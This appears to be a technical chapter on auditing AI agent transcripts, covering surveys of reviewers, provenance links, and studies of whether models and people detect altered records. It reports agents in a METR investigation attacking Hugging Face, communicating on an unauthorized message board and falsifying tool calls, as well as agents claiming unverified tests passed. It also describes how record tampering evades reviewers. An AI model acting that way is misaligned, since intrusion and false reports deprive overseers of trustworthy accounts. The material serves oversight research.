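Most people who use agents at work read transcripts less thoroughly than annotators do. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.9% said they review an agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% check its reasoning, logs or sequence of steps. Of the 107 people who answered later questions, 42.1% said they sometimes skip the reasoning or stop reading it early because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

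Several interviewees described not reading the AI's work closely. One, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said "I'm not going to read anything" and relied on testing the result. Another felt that following the reasoning too closely turned a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

The participants were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the real amount of reading could be lower. They may also overestimate what they learn from reading. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understand what their agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent.

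In the survey, 70.1% of practitioners said they pay closer attention to important or risky work, and 31.8% said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times. This is a sensible way to save time, but an agent that has done well on routine repairs may still fail on an unfamiliar one.

Many participants in the first Magentic-UI study focused on the final result, and some opened the transcript only if something in the result looked wrong. Checking this way catches errors that are visible in the result, such as an impossible total, but misses an estimated ticket price that looks plausible.

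Choosing passages at random avoids that problem, but it works much better for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose a run contains 441 items, the average in Zhan and colleagues' sample, and a reviewer reads 20 chosen at random. If 44 items are faulty, the reviewer has about an 88% chance of reading at least one of them. If only one is faulty, the chance is 20/441, or 4.5%, and the reviewer still has to recognize the fault.

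An agent could upload customer invoices in a single tool call. A reviewer worried about this would do better to search for every call that could send data out of the system and read those calls in full. The search would miss any kind of call the reviewer didn't think to include.

Of the 107 respondents, 57.9% want persistent information or audit logs, even though many of them don't always read what agents show them now. A developer who skips a transcript today may still need it when a customer reports a problem next month.

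### An incident with 1,300 transcripts

Nobody could read all the evidence in METR's August 2026 investigation. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open AI models. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done and why.

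They had two main sets of records:

- A copy of the message board contained 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 1,300 transcripts contained the agents' actions and their raw reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in model use. The agents searched for patterns and selected passages for people to inspect. The investigators checked the agents' work by hand where they could, but the agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to interpret without the surrounding context.

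The choice of transcripts affected the findings. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 that mentioned the message board, including some from the first set. METR substantially expanded and revised its report as it received more data.

The investigators estimated how much was still missing by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it, because most lacked a small part of the run. The transcripts also didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Some agents had communicated through other services,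 which the copy of the board didn't cover.

METR found no case in which an agent had successfully deleted or edited a message on the board. It thought such changes were unlikely to have materially affected its copy, but couldn't rule this out. It estimated that agents had deliberately falsified tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, though METR acknowledged that a sufficiently successful alteration might be undetectable from the transcript.

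The investigators also couldn't be sure that the models they used to read transcripts were accurate. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a malicious code submission without making clear that the submission was deceptive.

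GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that people couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available. Some of the anecdotes in METR's report come from transcripts that no person had read closely enough to verify what happened, so they are weaker evidence than the passages the investigators read in context themselves.

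## Linking each claim to the record behind it

A reviewer checking one sentence of an agent's report has to find the relevant part of the transcript, which can mean searching millions of tokens in a long run. A harness can shorten the search by storing a link from each claim to the action, inputs and files behind it. Such links are a form of *provenance*, information about where something came from and what produced it.

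### How a stored link works

In the billing run, the agent reported that all tests pass. A useful link for that claim has these parts:

- A *stable identifier* belongs permanently to one action or result. `call-4` isn't enough by itself, because other runs also have a fourth call, so the link includes the run's name, `r-118`.
- A *saved state* is a copy of the files as they stood at that moment. Programmers usually make one with Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project as *commits*.
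- A *binding* specifies which record an identifier or citation refers to.

The stored link could look like this:

```
{"claim": "All tests pass.",
 "run": "r-118", "entry": "call-4",
 "command": "pytest tests/test_dates.py",
 "files": "commit 3f2c91",
 "result": "results/r-118/call-4.txt"}
```

An auditor who opens the result finds "6 passed" and can see from the command that the agent ran only one test file. The auditor can then compare the commit with the delivered code. If the agent edited `billing/dates.py` again after call 4, the test result is genuine but applies to an older version of the program.

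The harness can store the command, the result and the commit without help from the agent. It usually can't determine which result the agent was relying on when it wrote "All tests pass", so the agent has to cite one. That citation is the agent's own account, like the rest of the report, and the agent may cite a result that doesn't support the claim.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves its states on a large scale. Its agents work in rounds, each testing one hypothesis through a series of queries to specialized agents. After each query, the system saves the agents' conversations, intermediate results and settings. It also commits the code and data to Git, with a message that gives the round and query.

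These saved states let the researchers repair a run in which some predictions came from the test data. The agents had to predict how mutations affect proteins without access to that data. An auditing model traced some stored predictions to a download of the data and identified the round in which the download happened. The researchers went back to the state saved at the end of round 5, blocked the sources of the data, and restarted from round 6.

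### A standard vocabulary for links

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published a common vocabulary for provenance in 2013. Its data model, PROV-DM, distinguishes entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing with an origin, such as a file or a test output. An *activity* is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so in PROV the developer is an agent too.

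PROV also names the relations between them. For the billing run, a harness could store these:

| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `wasDerivedFrom(report, result-4)` | The agent's report draws on the output "6 passed" |
| `wasGeneratedBy(result-4, call-4)` | The test run produced that output |
| `used(call-4, dates.py version 2)` | The test run read the repaired file |
| `wasGeneratedBy(dates.py version 2, call-2)` | The first edit produced the repaired file |
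| `wasAssociatedWith(call-2, coding agent)` | The coding agent was responsible for the edit |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(coding agent, developer)` | The agent was working for the developer |

An auditor can follow these statements from the report back to the edit and the person who asked for it. PROV doesn't check whether the statements are true. The harness can observe that call 4 produced result 4, but the statement in the first row depends on the agent's citation. Anyone who can rewrite the links can make a false claim look supported, so stored links need the protection against change that hash chains provide.

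*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the citations that agents write and tests what happens when the bindings are missing.

### A bank transfer with a missing link

The study uses saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a test environment with a simulated bank. The researchers had asked the agents to explain each action beforehand and to list the inputs it relied on. The list, called the *Basis*, contains short identifiers such as `in-3`.

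In one case, `rcase-001`, an agent reads a bill and then sends money to the account number on it:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| `act-01.result` | Text of the bill, including the recipient's account number |
| `act-02` | Transfer to that account |
| Basis for `act-02` | `in-3` |
| Row in the binding table | `in-3` refers to `act-01.result` |

An investigator might want to know whether the agent cited the record that the account number came from. Yun and colleagues define the answer with a rule:

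J = H ∩ m(B)

- H is the set of earlier outside records that contain the value in question. Here it contains only `act-01.result`. The bank's confirmation of the transfer repeats the account number, but it comes too late to be a source.
- B is the set of identifiers in the agent's Basis, here just `in-3`.
- m is the binding table, which converts each identifier into the location of a record. Here m(B) contains `act-01.result`.
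- ∩ means "keep whatever is in both sets".
- J is the set of records that contain the value and that the agent cited. In this case J contains `act-01.result`, so the agent did cite the bill.

If `in-3` referred to another file that didn't contain the account number, J would be empty. The number would still appear in the bill, but the agent wouldn't have cited the bill as the source.

An investigator without the table can find H by searching the record and read B in the agent's explanation, but usually can't work out J. The justified answer is then that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The exceptions are cases where the agent stored no Basis or an empty one, or where no earlier record contains the value. Of the 64 cases in the study, 36 were exceptions and 28 needed the table.

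Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read every case with and without the table. In the 28 cases that needed it, they answered as follows:

| Reader | Binding table | Correctly declined to answer | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
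| Sonnet | supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet made no mistakes finding the earlier records that contained the value. Its unsupported answers were only about which of those records the agent had cited. In 24 of the 28 cases, the agent had cited at least one record containing the value, so a reader who assumed it had would often be right.

If 22 of 26 guesses are right, an investigator who sees only the answers can't tell which four are wrong, and may have to defend one of them in a dispute over a payment. An ordinary accuracy score also hides the problem. Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number that Sonnet's evidence justified from 26 to 49.

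A second model's agreement wouldn't have been much of a safeguard, because Luna and Sonnet gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases without the table. Giving the identifiers random names that gave no clue to their meaning reduced Luna's unsupported answers from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

Even with the table, each model gave 15 unjustified answers out of 64. The errors included naming an extra record and declining to answer when the table contained enough information to do so. A simple program that searched for the value and applied the rule gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with and without the table. An auditor should therefore use a program for this kind of lookup, and a model or a person for questions that require judgment.

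No human investigators took part in the study, so it doesn't show whether people make the same mistakes or how much a binding table would help them. The researchers removed the bindings themselves, so the study also doesn't show how often real records lack them.

A supported answer shows only that the agent cited a record containing the account number. It does not show that the agent chose the account because of that record, or that the user approved the payment. In some of these runs, an attacker had added instructions to a document that the agent might read, so a fraudulent transfer could be correctly linked to the attacker's instructions.

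### Checking a research report against its record

Matching an account number is mechanical, but checking a claim in a research report often requires interpretation. Queen and colleagues tested whether a language model could check such claims against DiscoveryAgent's record.

The researchers took 50 claims from the report of a run in which agents built a classifier for variable stars, and altered 25 of them to make the research look better. They changed a number, removed a caveat or described a validation that the agents hadn't carried out. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol running in a coding agent's harness, labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated the test with five different selections of altered claims.

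Queen and colleagues report that an auditor with the full record identified false claims with a mean F1 of 0.965, compared with 0.268 for an auditor with only the report. Since half the claims were false, flagging every claim would have scored 0.667. The much lower score suggests that the auditor without the record flagged few of the false claims. These are hard to spot from the report alone because a changed number often looks no different from a correct one.

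The researchers ran the same test on Kosmos, another AI research system, and on a general coding agent that kept working on the same goal. Both left extensive records, but auditors found fewer of the altered claims in their reports. In one Kosmos claim, the share of stars with data in a particular color band had been changed from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The dataset summary didn't contain the true figure, only a pointer to another file that did.

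This comparison suggests that a record's organization affects how useful it is, but it is less well controlled than the comparison with and without the record. Each system had its own report and its own false claims, and Queen and colleagues designed the system that did best. They had other language models rate the difficulty of the claims without telling them which system each claim came from, and differences in difficulty didn't explain the gap.

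The researchers altered the reports and left the records intact, so the auditor could find the errors by comparing the two. An agent's own mistake is harder to find this way, because the report may accurately describe the agent's faulty method. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent had to identify *paralogs*, genes that arose by duplication of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as one family. A later audit uncovered the problem. A link from the conclusion to the code takes a biologist directly to the faulty definition, but the biologist still has to recognize that it is wrong.

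### People with an audit assistant

In a second experiment, Queen and colleagues tested whether a model could help people find errors. They generated a paper from an earlier stage of the protein run and used language models to insert 36 errors, after discarding any that were very easy to spot or almost impossible to find in the time available. Eight people each had an hour to look for problems, in a study meant to represent review by machine-learning researchers.

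Four of them had only the paper and the code. The other four also had DiscoveryAgent's saved states and an *audit assistant*, a model that answers questions about the record and points to the relevant files. The assistant could search and read the record but had no tools for editing it.

| Result | Paper and code only (4 people) | With saved states and assistant (4 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
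| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The researchers describe this as 14 times as many errors found. That ratio is very uncertain because each group had only four people, and the group without the assistant found one inserted error in total. If it had found two, the ratio would have been seven.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the AI assistant from that of the extra records, because the group with only the paper and code wasn't allowed to use any AI tools and couldn't see the saved states. Some of the inserted errors may have misrepresented the agents' logs, which this group had no way to check. To separate the two effects, a study would also need a group with an AI assistant but no saved states, and a group with the saved states but no assistant.

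People with the assistant still found only about a tenth of the inserted errors on average. Some of the reports that didn't match an inserted error may have been correct, since a paper written by a model can contain errors that nobody planted, but the study didn't count those errors.

In one exchange, the assistant flagged a statistical inconsistency, and a participant replied by pointing to a figure in the paper. The assistant then distinguished between the two quantities and withdrew its claim. This correction was useful, and it shows why a person should be ready to question the assistant. But a model that gives way too easily could also abandon a correct finding, so the participant should check the figure and the underlying data before accepting either version.

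### Finding the choices that a user should check

In both DiscoveryAgent experiments, the auditor had a list of claims or a paper to work through. But a user who delegates a long task may not know what to ask about, because the agent may have made an important choice without mentioning it.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models can bring such choices to a user's attention and point to the evidence. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each:

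- In *SpecGAP*, the researchers deleted an average of nearly five requirements from the description of a software project. The model has to find important behavior in the code that the description no longer mentions.
- In *SilentSwap*, they left the description alone but changed five behaviors in the code in ways that the existing tests don't detect. One example replaces an exact comparison of answers with a looser comparison of their meaning, which changes what an evaluation score means.
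- *FeedbackTrace* uses real sessions with coding agents from the SWE-chat collection. Each transcript ends just before the user objected to something. The model has to identify the choice that the user most needed to confirm, and cite one or two passages as evidence.

Only FeedbackTrace tests whether a model can read transcripts. The other two parts test whether it can compare code with a written description, which is closer to reviewing the output.

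Eight models took the tests, first with the original material and then with the help of a method called the *Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph*. For a transcript, a program groups each request with the actions and responses that followed it, sorts the groups by task, and keeps an identifier and location for every passage. No language model is involved in this step. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

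| Part | What the model had to do | Original material | Organized material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identify the missing requirements | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SpecGAP | Locate the evidence | 0.17–0.50 | 0.36–0.60 |
| SilentSwap | Explain the changes | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| SilentSwap | Locate the evidence | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identify the choice | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |
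| FeedbackTrace | Cite at least one correct passage | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

A program scored the evidence by comparing it with reference answers, and two other language models judged the rest. In FeedbackTrace, organizing the material helped all eight models cite the right evidence more often, but even the best model cited no correct passage in 39% of sessions.

For three of the models, Sun and colleagues found that the average share of sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third, where the typical input was about nine times as long. Organizing the material raised the figure for the longest sessions to about 53%.

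In these tests, every example contained something for the model to find. A user would also want to know how often a model raises an alarm about a session that doesn't need one. Sun and colleagues tested this with three models and 50 sessions of each type:

| Model | Hit rate, original | False-alarm rate, original | Hit rate, organized | False-alarm rate, organized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
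| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

Luna flagged nearly everything, so its warnings contained almost no information. GLM-5.3 improved the most with the organized material but still missed almost half the sessions that needed a warning.

The models might do better with more reasoning, since Sun and colleagues turned it off for six of the eight and set it to low for the other two. The benchmark, FeedbackTrace, may also overstate how well the models do, because it takes its answers from users' objections and so can't include an important choice that the user never noticed.

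The researchers also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with instructions to review its work at certain points. They gave it five research tasks based on problems people had reported in practice. In one, Codex had to confirm that a program could contact an outside service. Four checks passed, and without the review Codex reported that the verification succeeded. With the review, it traced the response to a saved copy, found that the program had made no live request, and reported that the connection remained unverified.

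Codex identified and disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the review, and in none without it. These examples illustrate how tracing a claim to its source can change a conclusion. However, Codex ran each task only once in each condition, and the review added instructions to look for problems as well as organized evidence, so the instructions alone might have produced some of the improvement.

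Even when a model knows that a run failed, it may not find out why. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,243 failed runs of web-search agents and asked them to find the decisive mistake, classify its cause and propose a repair. With GPT-5.5, the best existing method got all three right in 26.6% of runs. The researchers' own method, in which the model reads the run in three different ways and then compares the results with the evidence, got all three right in 32.3%. One person, helped by a language model, chose the reference answer for each run, so some of the models' answers may have differed from it because the decisive mistake was debatable.

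### What a model's reading leaves out

An assistant can save a person many hours of reading, but the person then sees only the parts of the record the assistant selected, in the assistant's words. The assistant may write that "the tests passed" without making clear whether those words came from the test program or the agent. The assistant may also describe an attempt as a success, or leave out a condition that limits a result.

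A summary can also hide how well the evidence supports an answer. In the bank-transfer case, Sonnet named the bill as the cited source both with and without the binding table, but the evidence supported that answer only when the table was included. Yun and colleagues recommend storing the status of a finding next to the record it cites, so that a later reviewer can see whether the evidence established the link, ruled it out, or did neither. They also recommend recording which evidence the reader had, because a later copy of the record may contain a binding that an earlier copy lacked.

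An identifier can make a reader wrongly believe they have seen the material behind it. The binding tables in the bank study sometimes listed the user's original request, but the researchers withheld its text. They asked the models whether the request contained the account number or other value in question. The only justified answer was that the evidence didn't show whether it did. Luna still gave a definite answer in 10 of 64 cases when given the table.

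Several summaries may separate a claim from its evidence. In DiscoveryAgent, the agent that runs an analysis sends a short account of it to the agent directing the research. At the end of each round, other agents, instructed to preserve important details, merge the round's report into a running memory and remove repetition. But if a claim in the final paper links only to this memory, an auditor can confirm only that two summaries agree. The claim also needs a link to the original output and the code that produced it.

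An auditor can reduce these risks by requiring the assistant to give the record's identifier and an exact passage for each finding. A program can then confirm that the passage exists in the cited record, which catches invented quotations and broken links. The auditor should still read the passage in context to decide whether it supports the finding, but checking passages this way takes far less time than reading the whole transcript.

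Linking each claim to the record doesn't help with errors that the assistant never reports. In the audit of the coding agent's research report, one of the altered claims no longer included the warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it, which can make the results look better than they are. The evidence for this was spread over several experiments in the record, and all three auditors who checked the claim missed it. A person who followed every link in their findings would have found nothing wrong and still not have known about the missing warning.

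## Whether reviewers notice an altered record

In the DiscoveryAgent tests, researchers altered the reports and left the records intact, so an auditor who opened the right file could find the true figure. If someone has also changed the record, it may match the false report, and the reviewer then has to notice the change by reading the record.

Dai and colleagues tested whether reviewers notice altered records. They took the records of real coding runs, changed one entry in some of them, and asked models and people which ones had been altered.

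### How the test works

Five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) each attempted 14 programming repair tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs. Eight of the tasks recreate failures from production systems in small new projects, and six come from a subset of SWE-bench. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 5, and each run lasted at most seven minutes.

A reader received the record that the harness had saved, plus two items that the researchers' own software had written. These were the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code by the end of it. Three models read the records, one run at a time: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had to answer three questions and quote the passages it relied on:

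1. What steps did the agent take?
2. What fault did it address, and did its change fix the fault?
3. Has anyone altered the record?

Thirty-three volunteers also took part, each doing only one job. Twenty looked for alterations, five named faults, five judged who had written the passages that models quoted, and three graded the models' answers.

A program made the altered records by copying 115 of the 140 records and changing one entry in each copy. The other 25 had no suitable entry to change. The program made 46 omissions, 28 rewrites and 41 fabrications. A rewrite might turn a failing test into a passing one or swap one file name for another.

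A clumsy alteration can leave errors that reveal it. Early versions of the program inserted an entry without giving it a new identifier and time, or deleted a message without adjusting the stored token counts. If a reader spotted these faults in the program, that would be little evidence that readers notice false content.

The researchers therefore screened the alterations by showing Claude Sonnet 5 each original beside its altered copy and asking which was altered. At first Claude was right for 84% of the pairs. The researchers repaired the program five times, until Claude was right for only 57.5%, which isn't significantly better than guessing. They then gave the same pairs to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was right for 61%, a little better than chance. It recognized 33 of the 41 fabrications, so some fabrications still contained traces that Claude had missed.

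Each altered copy also needs an unaltered copy for comparison. Real records contain errors, gaps and repeated attempts, so a reader who distrusts anything untidy would flag many altered copies without noticing the alterations. Flags on the unaltered copy show how often readers suspect the record anyway. The researchers put the two versions in separate sessions, and no volunteer saw both.

### Right answers with overrated evidence

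The model readers were good at working out what had gone wrong in the code. The table gives the share of runs in which each one named the fault, as judged by a majority of three model graders, one of which was DeepSeek V4 Pro itself. It also gives the share of quoted passages that were *corroborated*, meaning that they contained something other than the agent's own words:

| Reader | Named the fault from the final code | Named the fault with the record | Passages corroborated | Passages the reader called corroborated |
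|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 91% | 69% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 14% | 74% | 41% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 81% | 48% | 94% |

The difference between the first two columns overstates what a transcript adds, because readers with the record also had the failing test's output and the code changes. With only those two items, Claude named the fault in 64% of runs and DeepSeek in 39%. The transcript still helped a great deal, and Claude did just as well with the harness's record alone as with all three items.

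The percentages may be too high. Three volunteers graded a sample of the answers, including 25 that models had given with the record. The volunteers accepted 12 of the 25, whereas the majority of the model graders accepted 18. Claude might also have had an advantage in reading runs it had driven itself, but it named the fault in 83% of runs driven by DeepSeek and 88% of those driven by GPT-5.5.

Five volunteers each read one record per task. A majority named the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks, although only 41 of the 70 individual answers were correct.

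Readers did less well at reconstructing the run. The models' lists typically covered only 33% to 40% of the distinct actions the agent took on the task's files, but they seldom included an edit or command that hadn't happened.

All three models also overrated their evidence. A model makes this mistake if it quotes the agent's statement that all checks passed and labels the quotation as independent support. The last two columns of the table differ by 18 points for Claude, 55 for Gemini and 46 for DeepSeek. The material didn't contain 4% of Claude's quotations, 7% of Gemini's and 15% of DeepSeek's.

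A program used a fixed rule for each record format to classify passages as corroborated or not. Five volunteers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 82. They couldn't find the passage in ten of the others, and in seven they thought the classification was too lenient. The rule for aider was too lenient because it counted certain status lines as tool output. A stricter rule widens the three gaps to 24, 61 and 49 points.

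The researchers also predicted that Claude would overrate its evidence by at least 10 points on the runs driven by GPT-5.5, and it overrated it by 30. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on a model's account of how well the evidence supports a finding. A program can look up the source of each quoted passage, as Dai and colleagues' program did.

### How many alterations readers noticed

Three volunteers judged each record, and the table counts their majority verdict:

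| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered twins flagged | Omissions flagged | Rewrites flagged | Fabrications flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Volunteers | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini and Claude each gave the right verdict on 165 of the 230 records (72%). Gemini detected by far the largest share of the altered records, but it also wrongly flagged more unaltered ones than Claude did. DeepSeek was right on 64% and the volunteers on 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

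Gemini raised some false alarms because the researchers' software had replaced repeated text with placeholders, which Gemini often took as signs of tampering. SWE-agent's records contain many placeholders, and Gemini flagged 18 of the 20 unaltered SWE-agent twins. The researchers estimate that placeholders raised Gemini's overall false-alarm rate by about ten points.

Omissions were hard to notice. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the records with a missing entry and 20% of the unaltered records, so it could barely tell the two apart. A transcript with a deleted test failure can look just like one from an honest run.

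The volunteers had the most trouble with rewrites and caught only 7 of 28. Some of these should have been fairly easy to catch. When the program changed a test's verdict, it didn't change the error message and exit code to match, as a careful forger would.

Large alterations weren't easier for Claude to catch than small ones. The researchers divided the pairs into quarters by the size of the altered entry, and Claude caught between 44% and 53% of the alterations in each. Gemini flagged 28 of the 29 smallest alterations, but mostly because it flagged those records whether or not they had been altered. It also flagged 24 of their 29 unaltered twins. For the largest alterations, it flagged 20 of 27 altered copies and only 5 of their twins.

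Screening deliberately made the test difficult by removing careless alterations, which an auditor could expect to catch more often. Even so, Claude later caught 25 of the 48 alterations it had missed during screening, perhaps because it now had the failing test's output and the code changes to compare with the record.

A determined forger could also alter a record more convincingly than the program, which changed only one entry. The measured rates therefore apply to alterations of moderate quality.

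The human test doesn't show how well professional investigators would do. The volunteers were the researchers' acquaintances at their institution and received a drink as thanks. The researchers collected no demographic information. Each volunteer gave about 35 verdicts. Their median confidence fell from 52 in the first third to 39 in the last, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Taking the majority verdict of three volunteers didn't help much either. Majority verdicts were right 63% of the time, compared with 61% to 65% for individual verdicts, depending on the stage of the work. The volunteers agreed with one another fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 (a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two people). Voting corrected few errors because the volunteers often missed the same alterations.

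The runs were also short compared with the transcripts of many millions of tokens in METR's investigation. A long transcript gives a forger more places to hide a change, but it also contains more entries that might contradict the change. This test can't show which effect is stronger.

### How the question changes the answer

In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records during the run, instead of altering them afterward. They used aider on the same 14 tasks and produced two sets of false records. One set omitted the model's first reply, and the other added a paragraph in which the agent claimed to have rerun all the tests successfully. Two models read these records and 14 honest ones.

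The researchers asked whether each record was a faithful account of the run or whether it left out, changed or added something. The models called the following records unfaithful:

| Reader | Honest records | Reply left out | False paragraph added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 of 13 | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Neither model could reliably distinguish records with a missing reply from honest ones. DeepSeek labelled most records unfaithful regardless of their content. Claude identified every false paragraph, but each gave good reason for suspicion because it described a test run with no output anywhere in the record.

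When the researchers asked Claude only what had happened, it quoted the same paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. When they asked whether anyone had altered the record after the run, it flagged 9 of the 14. To find false entries, a reviewer should therefore ask directly whether the record is faithful and check for claimed actions with no matching tool call or result. The direct question also increased false alarms on honest records, from 3 of 14 to 5 of 13 for Claude and from 7 of 14 to 11 for DeepSeek.

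### What a flag is worth when alterations are rare

Half the records in the main test contained an alteration. If altered records are much rarer in practice, most flags will be wrong. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on the hit rate *h*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the share *p* of records that contain an alteration:

precision = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose an auditor gives reviewers 10,000 records, 100 of which have been altered. Reviewers who perform like the volunteers would flag about 37 of the altered records and about 947 of the 9,900 unaltered ones. Fewer than 4% of their flags would be correct.

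The same calculation for every reader, using the exact counts from the test, gives these results:

| Reader | Flags that are right if half the records are altered | Flags that are right if 1 in 100 is altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71% | 2.4% |
| Volunteers | 79% | 3.7% |

The rate of 1 in 100 is only an illustration, and the false-alarm rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the volunteers' false-alarm rate runs from 5.4% to 16.3%. About 6% of their flags would be right at the low end of that interval, and about 2% at the high end. The corresponding figures for Claude are 17% and 4%.

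Rereading the volunteers' 984 flagged records to clear the false alarms would take 130 to 200 hours. This estimate uses the pace in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), where human reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each of about 225 agent runs, looking for invented or unsupported content. The study's records were unaltered, so it can't show whether people notice tampering, but its reading times are realistic. A second reading might not settle many cases, because the second reader would have the same record as the first.

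A verdict that a record is sound isn't very reassuring either. About 0.7% of the records that the volunteers passed would still be altered, compared with 1% of all records.

Reviewers who caught altered records at the same rate as the volunteers could flag no more than about 4 in 1,000 unaltered records if at least half their flags were to be right. A test with 115 unaltered records is too small to confirm a rate that low. An auditor can still use flags to decide which records to check first against other evidence, because a record the volunteers flagged would be nearly four times as likely to be altered as the average record.

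### When a simple rule does better

Models can also miss defects that a short program would catch. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested this on agents that configure computer networks. When the agents finish, trusted software queries the routers and collects the answers in a dossier. Fixed rules check the dossier, and a model then decides whether it shows that the job is complete.

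The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each, 24 in all. Each version had one defect that a reader could see in the text:

- It contained an outdated snapshot of the network.
- It attributed some output to a command that wasn't among those declared for the task.
- It relied on an observation that a later one contradicted.
- It presented a summary from a monitoring system as raw output from a router.

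The altered dossiers passed the existing fixed rules, which didn't cover these defects. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every dossier three times, in random order and without labels. Each time, both accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones. A rule-based program the researchers wrote for the four defects accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected the 24 altered ones.

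The program's perfect score is unsurprising, because the people who wrote it knew which defects to look for. The score does show that the dossiers contained the evidence needed to reject them. The models' result is harder to generalize, since the 24 altered dossiers came from only six originals. Unlike the readers of the coding records, the models had to decide whether the evidence supported completion. Claude's responses to the false paragraph suggest that a direct question about the record might have produced more suspicion.

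Two models each read 24 altered dossiers three times, and all 144 judgments were wrong. An auditor who relied on repeated readings or a second model's agreement would have been confident in the wrong answer.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 27 dossiers of evidence that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, belonged to a different request or was out of date. A method that judged only the content accepted them all, while fixed rules that checked the source and age of each item rejected them all. Adding a model to the rules made no difference. The rules depend on trusted software to record where and when it collected each item, and they wouldn't catch a router that reported a false state.

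A rule can also be too superficial. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, built 64 artificial cases to test whether an agent's records are sufficient to answer questions about one of its decisions, such as who authorized it and which policy applied. In 56 of the cases, evidence was missing or contradictory. The test involved no human or model readers, only automatic checks:

| What the check required | Cases accepted | Accepted wrongly |
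|---|---|---|
| A trace of the decision exists | 56 of 64 | 48 |
| A signed or hash-chained log entry, or similar record, exists | 40 of 64 | 32 |
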